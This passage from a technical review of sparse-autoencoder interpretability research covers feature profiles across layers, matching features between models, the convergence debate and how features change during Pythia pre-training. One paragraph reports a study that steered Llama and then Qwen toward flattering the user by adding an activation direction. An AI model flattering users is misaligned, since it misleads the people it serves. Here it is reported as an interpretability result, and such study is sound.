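Li and colleagues also measured how clumped the points are. They estimated the entropy of the cloud from the distance $r_i$ between each point and its *k*-th nearest neighbour. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, this is

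$$H = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln r_i + \text{constant}$$

They compared it with the entropy of a Gaussian cloud that has the same covariance, which is the highest possible:

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{d}{2}(1 + \ln 2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln \lambda_i$$

Clustering entropy is $H_{\text{gauss}} - H$. In 100 dimensions, if the points clumped so that every $r_i$ halved but the covariance stayed the same, clustering entropy would rise by 100 ln 2, or about 69.

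The clustering result for middle layers is unclear. Li and colleagues describe these layers as especially clustered, which by their definition should mean higher clustering entropy, but they report lower entropy there. Their published formula also omits the factor of ½ before the sum, which would distort comparisons between layers if they used the formula as written. The eigenvalue slopes are therefore better evidence that middle layers differ.

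### Following latents from one layer to the next

Lieberum and colleagues list matching latents across adjacent layers as an open problem. The simplest approach is to compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, as in the seed studies. This can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes stays there unless a later layer changes it.

McDougall and colleagues instead estimate how strongly an earlier latent would activate a later one by taking the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. If the dot product is 0.9 and the earlier latent has an activation of 4, it adds 3.6 to the later latent's input, assuming the layers in between don't change that direction. They needed this method because they built crosscoders from single-layer SAEs and found that latents from different layers often represented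 almost the same concept. Starting with the earliest layer, they selected latents and excluded the closest match to each in later layers.

A crosscoder removes the need to match latents across layers, because each latent has a separate decoder vector for each of several layers. The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders span four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through the model. A latent reads from one of these layers and can help reconstruct that layer and the later ones.

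A match between latents in two layers doesn't show that the later layer uses the information, which may just remain in the residual stream. Latents with similar decoder vectors may not even fire on the same text. In one Pythia dictionary, Zhang and Wang found that a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" had a decoder similarity of 0.74, which the usual threshold of 0.7 would count as a match. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

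The shared seed in Gemma Scope, which Paulo and Belrose reported, creates another problem. Dictionaries of the same width for the same model's residual stream have the same shape, so latent number 500 presumably starts with the same direction in every layer. Suppose that after training, two latents with the same number each have a cosine similarity *c* with this starting direction, and that the parts they learned have a similarity ρ. The similarity between the latents is then

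$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\rho$$

Korznikov and colleagues found that many latents early in SAE training have a similarity *c* of 0.8 to their starting directions. At that value, two latents with the same starting direction have a similarity of 0.64 even if they learned unrelated things, and a similarity ρ of 0.17 between the learned parts is enough to reach 0.7. If the SAEs had different seeds, latents this close to their starting directions would not match. Gemma Scope's SAEs trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so many of their latents may have moved further. At a *c* of 0.4, the shared start adds only 0.16. Dead latents are the worst case, because they tend to stay near their starting directions and so can match almost perfectly across layers.

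Researchers can check for this by counting how many matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries. If the numbering were unrelated, one-to-one matching would produce about one such pair by chance in the whole dictionary. It is better to match layers using SAEs with different seeds, which Gemma Scope 2 provides at four layers for one combination of width and L0. Researchers then need to compare the match rate between layers with the rate between seeds at a single layer. If 50% of latents match between seeds at one layer and 45% match between two layers with different seeds, most of the latents that could continue from one layer to the other do so.

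The shared seed probably doesn't explain why the layers form groups with similar dense subspaces. Every layer had the same seed, so the seed alone would make all the layers similar.

### Activation scale and outliers

Layer profiles might reflect the size of the activations instead of what the layers compute, because the length of an activation can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. If activations are ten times longer in one layer, squared errors are a hundred times larger, so the same sparsity penalty has much less influence and more latents become active. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divide each layer's activations by a constant so that their average squared length is 1, and He and colleagues do something similar. With this scaling, differences in overall activation size are unlikely to explain differences between layers.

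However, dividing by a constant doesn't change γ, the ratio of the activations' mean to the variation around it, and this ratio largely determined how many latents died in different layers of the protein model ESM3. A few extreme tokens can also distort the scaling. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation of length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The average squared length is about 1,001, so scaling shrinks an ordinary token's activation to a length of about 0.03, and the sparsity penalty then matters far more than reconstructing it. Both projects reduce this risk by leaving out the token that marks the start of a text, which often has very large activations.

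This objection applies mainly to counts, such as the share of dead or dense latents in each layer. It doesn't explain why some latents track the first letter of the next token or a word's part of speech. Large activations can also be part of what a layer computes, since Gemma seems to use the length of its residual stream to control how certain its predictions are. Removing outliers before training an SAE could therefore remove a real feature. A more careful test would report γ for each layer and train SAEs with and without centring the activations.

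### What an abnormal profile could reveal

An abnormal profile could show which layer to investigate. If nearly all the latents after a layer matched those before it, even with different seeds, the layer might be adding very little. If latents in the middle layers still responded mostly to single tokens, the model might not have learned to combine information across a passage. A sudden rise in dense latents at one layer could mean that a few directions had come to dominate its activations.

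Researchers can detect the first and third of these problems with less compute than a dictionary requires, by measuring the size of each layer's output and the variance along its main directions. A dictionary is more useful for the second, because it shows what the latents respond to. Researchers could not identify the cause from any of these signs, and it could be the training data, the learning rate or the architecture.

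Researchers also need to know how much healthy models vary, because the last layers can look abnormal when nothing is wrong. Gemma 2 2B has more dense latents in those layers, and when He and colleagues applied their SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of Llama, only the last layer's SAEs did noticeably worse. The taxonomy of dense latents and the eigenvalue slopes both come from a single training run of Gemma 2 2B, so they don't establish a normal range. The repeated Pythia runs in *PolyPythias* could help provide one. Researchers could then train a model with a deliberate fault, such as too high a learning rate, and check whether its profile falls outside that range.

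## Whether different models learn the same features

To judge whether a model's feature profile is abnormal, researchers need to know how much profiles vary among healthy models of the same kind. If 3% of a new model's latents are dense, that is unusual when healthy models have between 0.4% and 0.8%, but uninformative when they have anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. To find this range, researchers have to compare separately trained models, not several SAEs for one model.

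Models could resemble each other in three ways. Individual features might recur, so that two models both have one for Arabic script. The relations between features might recur, as when two models both arrange the days of the week in a circle, even if the circles lie in different planes. Or only the overall distribution might recur. For example, a model trained on French and one trained on Chinese could have few features in common but the same histogram of activation frequencies. Diagnosing how a model was trained requires only that the distribution recur, but most research has tested individual features or their relations.

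### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Early comparisons used neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for neurons that fire on the same tokens. For neuron *i* in one model, they found the highest correlation ρ with any neuron *j* in each other model *m*. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline $\bar\rho$, which they got by randomly rotating each layer of the other model. Rotation keeps the layer's information but mixes its neurons together. The excess correlation is the average difference:

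$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. By this rule, about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal, compared with about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as a comma in the previous token or a medical text, and fired less often than other neurons in their layer. A neuron's best match tended to be at a similar depth in the other model.

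The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no principled way to choose one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on GPT2-small models three quarters of the way through training and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 hardly needs about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is difficult to believe without a control that removes equal numbers from each group.

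Two models could have a low share of universal neurons and still represent the same things, because each could spread the same features over different combinations of neurons. SAEs are meant to remove this obstacle to comparing models.

### Matching latents between models

Latents from different models can't be matched by cosine similarity, because the models' activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through two models with the same tokenizer and paired each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in the other model's SAE whose activity correlated with it most. They removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents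 shared a partner. About 10–30% of pairs usually remained.

Next, they tested whether the paired latents are arranged the same way in both models, using two measures on the decoder vectors. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of each set of vectors. It then finds pairs of directions, one from each space, along which the latents' positions correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the distances have the same ranking in both.

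A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose three latents are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one model, and at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2) in the other. The only difference is that one axis is stretched, which SVCCA ignores, so it gives a perfect score of 1 if it keeps both directions. But the closest pair is the first and second latents in one model and the first and third in the other, so the RSA score is only 0.5.

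Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA of 0.70 and an RSA of 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings of the same latents. Even Gemma 1 2B and its own instruction-tuned version had an RSA of only 0.25, with an SVCCA of 0.84. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B had an SVCCA of 0.3 at layer 25, after filtering removed 93% of the pairs.

Agreement was highest between middle layers. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M. Layer 0 was no more similar to other layers than chance. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. In one pair of Pythia layers, 24 emotion latents had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 time latents had a score of 0.59. Shuffling the pairs within each group lowered the scores to 0.15 and 0.05. Small groups therefore get higher scores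 by chance, so one can't conclude that emotion latents are more universal than time latents.

One weakness of the random-pairing baseline is that real pairs had to share a top token, while shuffled pairs didn't. Some of the similarity could therefore come from relationships already present in the network's word embeddings, before any layer processes them. A better baseline would shuffle only among latents that respond to the same tokens.

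Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70M with a randomised copy that kept its learned token embeddings, and found very little similarity. This is some evidence that training matters, but even between trained models, they kept only 2–4% of feature pairs from their own SAEs, which they trained on 100 million tokens. They also didn't compare two random networks with each other. Two random networks might be similar, and comparing them would show more directly how much similarity comes from the text.

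All of these models are transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, extended the comparison to Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They measured how similar the SAE latents are in the two architectures and found that Mamba's circuits were structurally analogous to a transformer's, with some differences.

### Dictionaries for several models at once

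Matching separate dictionaries probably understates how much models share, because even two SAEs trained on the same model differ. In a GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, they differed in about a quarter of their latents. Training one dictionary on several models avoids this problem but is biased toward overstating how much the models share.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders on pairs of models from different families, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Each latent *i* has a decoder vector $d_i^A$ for one model and $d_i^B$ for the other. Their relative length shows which model the latent belongs to:

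$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

An *R* of 0.5 means that both models use the latent equally, and 1 means that only model A uses it. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more. Even among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the average *R* was only 0.89, so a typical latent's decoder vector for Qwen was still about an eighth as long as its vector for Llama. On artificial data with known features, crosscoders also learned the shared features before those exclusive to one model.

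To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some latents for each model. These included one in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Such differences could well come from the models' training. But the researchers chose how many latents to reserve (5% in this experiment), so the crosscoder can't be used to measure what share of features is exclusive. On artificial data, their method found more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

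To test whether the shared latents also correspond in a useful way, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found without the crosscoder, and expressed it in terms of the shared latents. They then rebuilt the direction from Qwen's decoder vectors for those latents. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in a similar way. This is better evidence of shared relations than a similarity score, because it predicts an effect on behaviour.

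*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. A shared latent's activity typically had a correlation of 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as for the best matches between separate SAEs.

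Training encouraged this agreement directly. For half of the training examples, a joint vote across the models selected the latents, and each model's latents also had to reconstruct the other models' activations. A fairer test is to train the dictionary on three models, freeze it, and attach the fourth by training only a new encoder and decoder. This explained about 98% as much of the variance in the fourth model's activations as that model's own SAE did. However, the new decoder can give each latent any direction, so a network with random weights might also fit fairly well. Attaching such a network would show how much of the 98% depends on what the models have learned.

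Two models can detect the same thing and use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each latent reflects patterns in the input and how strongly it affects the output. For shared latents, these scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on one representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this is right, the normal range for feature statistics might narrow as models improve. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each one, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.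 Their method measures the arrangement of inputs, whereas Lan and colleagues measured the arrangement of latents.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity scores rise by chance when representations have more dimensions. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which image goes with which caption and repeated the whole analysis. If τ is a score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

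$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

With a τ of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.14. After calibration, measures of overall similarity, including SVCCA, no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one of them, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. This is a good reason not to compare raw SVCCA scores between models of different sizes. It doesn't undermine the SVCCA of 0.70 between the two Gemma models, because random pairings scored almost zero.

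Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. To compare models at a large scale without comparing distances, the paper links all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counts the links that two models share. This overlap generally rose with model capacity, as the overlap of neighbours did. Requiring the distances to agree as well weakened both trends. The low RSA scores for SAE latents fit this pattern, since RSA depends on distances.

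*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger objection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just by distinguishing cars from birds. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, while the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 35% and 62%. Recent language models also didn't continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

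This is a serious problem for the claim that text and images lead to one representation, but a smaller one for comparisons between language models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category and used RSA to compare the models' distances between captions. The scores were 0.94 to 0.98, even between model families. Language models therefore seem to arrange texts much more consistently than their SAEs arrange latents. Some of the difference may come from the SAEs, in which case the normal range would be wider for latents than for activations.

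### Shared training data

Models may share features because they learned from the same data. The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared had identical training data, as did the Pythia models in the study by Lan and colleagues. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same internet text. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) accepts that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's large models. It argues that shared data can't be the whole explanation, because vision and language models also resemble each other and because untrained networks show almost no similarity. The second reason rules out architecture but not shared data, since untrained networks haven't learned from any data.

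It would be better to vary the data and keep everything else the same. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares four vision models that differ only in their training images. It scores how well the dimensions of each model's representation recur in a set of 162 other models:

| Training images | Universality score |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
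| Varied photographs (OpenImages) | 0.102 |
| Varied objects (ImageNet) | 0.106 |

The model trained on faces scored about half as high as the one trained on ImageNet, so training data seems to matter. But the 162 models averaged 0.196, well above all four, so other properties of a model probably matter at least as much. The paper warns that the comparison can't isolate the effect of diverse data. If many of the other models learned from photographs like those in ImageNet, a model trained on ImageNet would score higher just because its data resembled theirs.

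Lan and colleagues compared two SAEs for Pythia-70M that differed only in their training text, one using the Pile and the other a different collection. The SAEs were similar at layers 1, 3 and 5 but had almost nothing in common at layers 2 and 4. The Pile SAE also had about 80 times as much training text, so the difference isn't only due to the source of the text.

The shared-data explanation counts against the idea that models discover the structure of the world, but it is helpful for diagnosis. A feature census can provide information about the training data only if the features depend on that data, in which case a missing group of features could indicate a gap in it. The test proposed earlier, which changes only the language model's training data, could settle whether features depend on the data if researchers also varied the model's seed and checked whether feature statistics differ more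 between datasets than between seeds.

### How narrow the normal range is

For most population statistics, the normal range is unknown. The table gives the closest available evidence, including results from earlier sections.

| Statistic | Values in separately trained models |
|---|---|
| Explained variance, same SAE method | 0.81 to 0.87 in four language models |
| Universal neurons, threshold of 0.5 | 1.3% to 4.2% in three language models |
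| Stable latents, width of 16,384 | 42% in Pythia-160M, 68% in Gemma 2 2B (one layer each) |
| Dead latents, same SAE settings | Almost none in GPT-2, 72% in AlphaFold3 |
| Token entropy | Rises with depth in Pythia; no range for other families |
| Dense latents and decoder eigenvalue slopes by layer | Gemma 2 2B only |
| L0 and average activation frequency | Mostly set by the researcher |
| Shape of the activation-frequency histogram | No comparable measurements |

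Explained variance has the narrowest range. In the separate SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained for comparison, it differed between models by up to 0.06. Three runs of the shared dictionary with different seeds agreed to within 0.003 for each model, so the differences between models are probably real. But the models come from four developers and differ in architecture, data and training, so a fault that changed explained variance by 0.03 could easily go unnoticed.

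The repeated Pythia runs in *PolyPythias* would be a narrower reference group, but ten runs at each model size would be enough to identify only large departures from normal. If all ten are healthy, an eleventh healthy run has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of falling outside their range on a given statistic. With five independent statistics, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is about 63%.

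## How feature populations change during pre-training

Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids much of the variation between separately trained models, because the checkpoints share an architecture, a dataset and a random starting point. A difference between the features found in two checkpoints therefore comes either from the training in between or from the SAEs. These two causes are hard to separate, because latents are in a different order in each newly trained SAE, and some latents found with one SAE are missing from another.

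### Three ways to follow a latent

Xu and colleagues start each SAE from the previous one so that latents keep their numbers. For Pythia-410M, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens at step 0, then adjusted it to each later checkpoint with only 5 to 15 million. This method may create some of the continuity that researchers want to measure, and early latents might fill places in the dictionary that later features need. To check, they ran the chain backwards, from the finished model to step 0, and found that features formed in much the same way. A latent can still change its meaning while keeping its number, especially when checkpoints are far apart.

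Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints, for four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M, so their method doesn't build in continuity between checkpoints. They then ran 20,000 tokens through the SAEs and paired latents one to one if their activities had a correlation of at least 0.5. This method errs toward understating how long features persist, because a chain of matches breaks whenever one SAE misses a feature. If an unchanged feature had an 80% chance of a match between two SAEs, it would be matched across all five intervals in a chain only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$).

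The crosscoder of Ge and colleagues is a single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints together. If $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation on token *x* at checkpoint θ, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{enc}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{enc}\Big)$$

$$\hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W^{\theta}_{dec}\,f(x) + b^{\theta}_{dec}$$

where σ is a JumpReLU function. The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors at all checkpoints, plus the penalty on activity times decoder length described earlier. The threshold also takes decoder length into account, so a latent can be off at one checkpoint and on at another.

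Sharing a dictionary across checkpoints reduces accuracy only slightly. At each checkpoint, the crosscoders had about the same L0 and explained variance as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

### Decoder length as a measure of strength

Ge and colleagues treat the length (or norm) of a latent's decoder vector at a checkpoint as the strength of the feature at that checkpoint. For example, if a latent has an activity of 2 on some token, and its decoder vectors have lengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 2 to the reconstructions for those checkpoints.

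They tested this measure on a crosscoder with 6,144 latents for Pythia-160M. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires. On average, the classifier's error correlated with decoder length at −0.867. So when a latent's decoder vector is long, the information it represents is usually easy to read from the activations, though the model might not use it.

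Multiplying a latent's activity by ten and dividing all its decoder vectors by ten leaves every reconstruction unchanged. For each latent, therefore, only the shape of the curve of its vector lengths is meaningful, and longer vectors don't show that one latent is stronger than another.

Second, Ge and colleagues scale the activations at every checkpoint to the same average length. If a feature's contribution stays the same while the activations triple in length, its decoder vector shrinks to a third. A falling curve may therefore mean only that other parts of the activation grew. Something similar happened in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. Information about token position dominated its activations early in training, and the latents for individual tokens had short vectors at first and peaked later than in Pythia.

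### Latents present at the start and latents that emerge

Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M (98,304 latents) and of Pythia-6.9B (32,768 latents).

Most latents follow one of two patterns. Initialisation latents exist before training, weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, and then gradually decline. Emergent latents start to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different times after that. The existence of initialisation latents fits the finding that SAEs extract latents for single words from random networks. Most latents in the first two layers of Pythia-160M are initialisation latents.

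Emergent latents usually last. Most had a decoder length above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most checkpoints are early in training, so a latent's share of checkpoints can differ from its share of training. A latent that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%). One that appeared at step 14,000 and lasted to the end would be present at 12 (38%), despite lasting for 90% of training.

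Emergent latents also change direction sharply around step 1,000. Their new directions are almost at right angles to the old ones, and they rotate more slowly afterwards. Their decoder vectors are very short before step 1,000, which weakens this as evidence of a reorganisation, because the direction of a vector that contributes almost nothing may be close to arbitrary. The change in direction and the growth in length could therefore reflect the same event.

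More complex latents tend to peak later, but the link is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). This rating's correlation with peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. The order is clearer for a few types of latents in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents for repeated sequences or particular contexts appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

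Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the activation space the latents occupy. The dimensionality of latent *i* at one checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is its decoder vector and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Two latents of length 1 at right angles each have a dimensionality of 1. If the angle between them is 60°, each has 0.8, and if they point the same way, each has 0.5.

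In both models, total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues interpret this as training compressing the initialisation latents to make room for the emergent ones. The total ended at about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. It was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because that model's crosscoder had fewer latents relative to the size of the space. The fall and rise are therefore more informative than the final level.

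### Sudden or gradual emergence

Xu and colleagues found that most features form gradually. They took the 25 tokens in context that activate a latent most strongly at the end of training, and measured how similar the model's activations on them were at each earlier checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{top examples}) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random examples})$$

Each term is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. If the top examples have an average similarity of 0.9 and random ones have 0.6, the score is 0.3. The scores fit the three phases described earlier. Scores for single tokens were high from the start, while scores for broader concepts rose smoothly and then levelled off.

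The smoothness depends partly on how the scores are plotted. The axis for training steps is logarithmic, so a rise from step 1,000 to step 10,000 looks long even though it takes only 6% of training. Averaging over 25 examples could also hide sudden changes in individual examples if they happen at different times.

Ge and colleagues found that some features emerged quickly and others slowly, but some of the fast cases seem to come from the crosscoder rather than the model. Three latents in their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for a while and vanished, and no two existed at the same time. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one latent for this concept, so the model seems to have represented it continuously. Wider crosscoders divided the concept into more latents.

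Feature splitting can happen over time. A crosscoder latent has one pattern of activity for the whole of training, so if a feature gradually starts to fire on different text, a wide crosscoder can represent it better with a series of latents. The dictionary then shows several births and deaths even though the model has only refined one feature. Ge and colleagues found this mainly in latents that fire often, and describe it as rare. Researchers should still repeat a count of births at several widths before treating it as a property of training.

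Both sets of results are compatible with many latents beginning to form at about the same time and then strengthening at different speeds. But Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so its checkpoints can't show whether the onset took ten steps or several hundred. The Stanford GPT-2 models would allow a better test because they have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000.

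### Drift after the meaning has settled

A latent's direction can keep changing after its meaning has become stable. Xu and colleagues compared each decoder vector with its final version and found that most turned a long way during training. The directions settled only late, and many kept turning after the kind of text that activates their latents had stopped changing.

Stecher and colleagues found a similar difference in latents that persist through training. At step 1,000, these latents' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones and became more similar over the rest of training. Using separate SAEs probably lowers the similarity between directions at all checkpoints, but it wouldn't explain the steady rise.

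If directions drift this much, matching latents between checkpoints by cosine similarity would overstate how many features disappear. Matching them by the tokens they fire on is safer. But updating an SAE might move its decoder vectors even if the model stayed the same. Researchers could measure this effect by training the SAE for another 15 million tokens on an unchanged checkpoint.

A feature's meaning can also become narrower. One latent that Xu and colleagues followed fired on "firm" at step 0, whether the word meant a company or described something solid. By the end of training, its top examples were all about companies. As with the earlier example of "trainers", token entropy would not reflect this change.

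### A small set of persistent latents

Stecher and colleagues looked for latents that stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, and call them the carrier scaffold. Of these, 73% and 59%, respectively, were already present at step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest.

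The definition favours early latents, because a latent has to appear by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also report that under a stricter rule, which requires a latent to be present at all six checkpoints, every persistent latent was present at step 1,000. This follows from the rule itself, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

To test whether these latents matter, they switched off the whole set in all four layers at once and measured the rise in prediction loss in nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). They compared this with two control groups of about the same size, using a hierarchy in which one latent is above another if it fires on many of the same tokens and also on others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

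| Latents switched off | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| High in the hierarchy, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Persistent latents had the largest effect in both models, but in Pythia-160M their interval overlaps considerably with that of non-persistent latents high in the hierarchy, so the extra effect of persistence is uncertain. In Pythia-410M the intervals are well separated, but the bottom group, which should have had almost no effect, had a larger effect than the non-persistent group above it. A latent's position in the hierarchy is therefore not a reliable guide to its importance.

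Nearly all of the effect in Pythia-160M came from 19 of the 51 latents. These 19 are hard to interpret, and many respond to broken characters or fragments of East Asian text. Switching them off raised the loss by 0.91 nats, compared with 0.001 for the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and sentence openings. This makes it hard to describe the persistent set as the core of what the model learned about language.

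The SAEs were also trained on very little data. Each saw about 256,000 tokens (4,000 steps on batches of 64), compared with 800 million for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. Stecher and colleagues ignored any latent that fired on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. With 32 of 49,152 latents active at a time, the average frequency in Pythia-160M was 0.065%, so they studied only latents that fired at least about eight times as often as average.

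### Predicting which latents persist

Stecher and colleagues used six statistics of each latent's firing at step 1,000 to predict which latents would persist, with an AUROC of 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. The best predictors were how broadly a latent fires and how many narrower latents it contains.

Because so few latents persist, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 can still be wrong about most of the latents it ranks highest. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000 persisted, and only four of those were among the predictor's top 37. That is about nine times better than random guessing, which would have found 0.4 on average.

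The predictor may also have identified latents that SAEs find reliably, which are not necessarily the ones the model keeps. Gerasimov and colleagues found that frequent latents are more likely to reappear even when only the SAE's seed changes. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their study with other seeds, the number of persistent latents varied by no more than 12%, but a stable count is consistent with both explanations. A better control would be to match latents between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, then test whether breadth predicts survival between checkpoints beyond what it predicts between seeds.

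### A layer whose latents disappeared

The last layer of Pythia-160M had no persistent latents. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents fell from 612 to 39, and almost the same few fired on every token. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the number of active latents.

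Stecher and colleagues trace this to the activations, whose effective dimension fell from 84 to 13 between step 80,000 and the end of training. The model's loss meanwhile kept falling smoothly. The count of latents therefore revealed a large change that the loss didn't, although it isn't clear that the change was a fault. Effective dimension showed the same change and can be measured without an SAE. The pattern resembles what Simon and colleagues found when the mean activation is large compared with the variation around it, so calculating γ at each checkpoint would be a useful test.

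### The learning-rate warm-up

The turn near step 1,000 might come from Pythia's learning rate, which rises steadily from a very low value until step 1,430 and is at 70% of its peak by step 1,000. This warm-up is the same length for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, so the similar timing of their turns can't show whether the amount of data or the learning rate is responsible.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test in *Learning to Read Out*. A model's final matrix has one row of output weights $w_v$ for each token *v*, and the token's score is $h \cdot w_v$, where *h* is the final activation. The researchers trained a crosscoder on these rows at 32 checkpoints, so each latent represents a group of tokens whose output weights change together.

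In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the output weights reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, a period that includes the end of the learning-rate warm-up. Their rows also came to reflect meaning at about this time. In Pythia-160M, a linear classifier could identify all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000.

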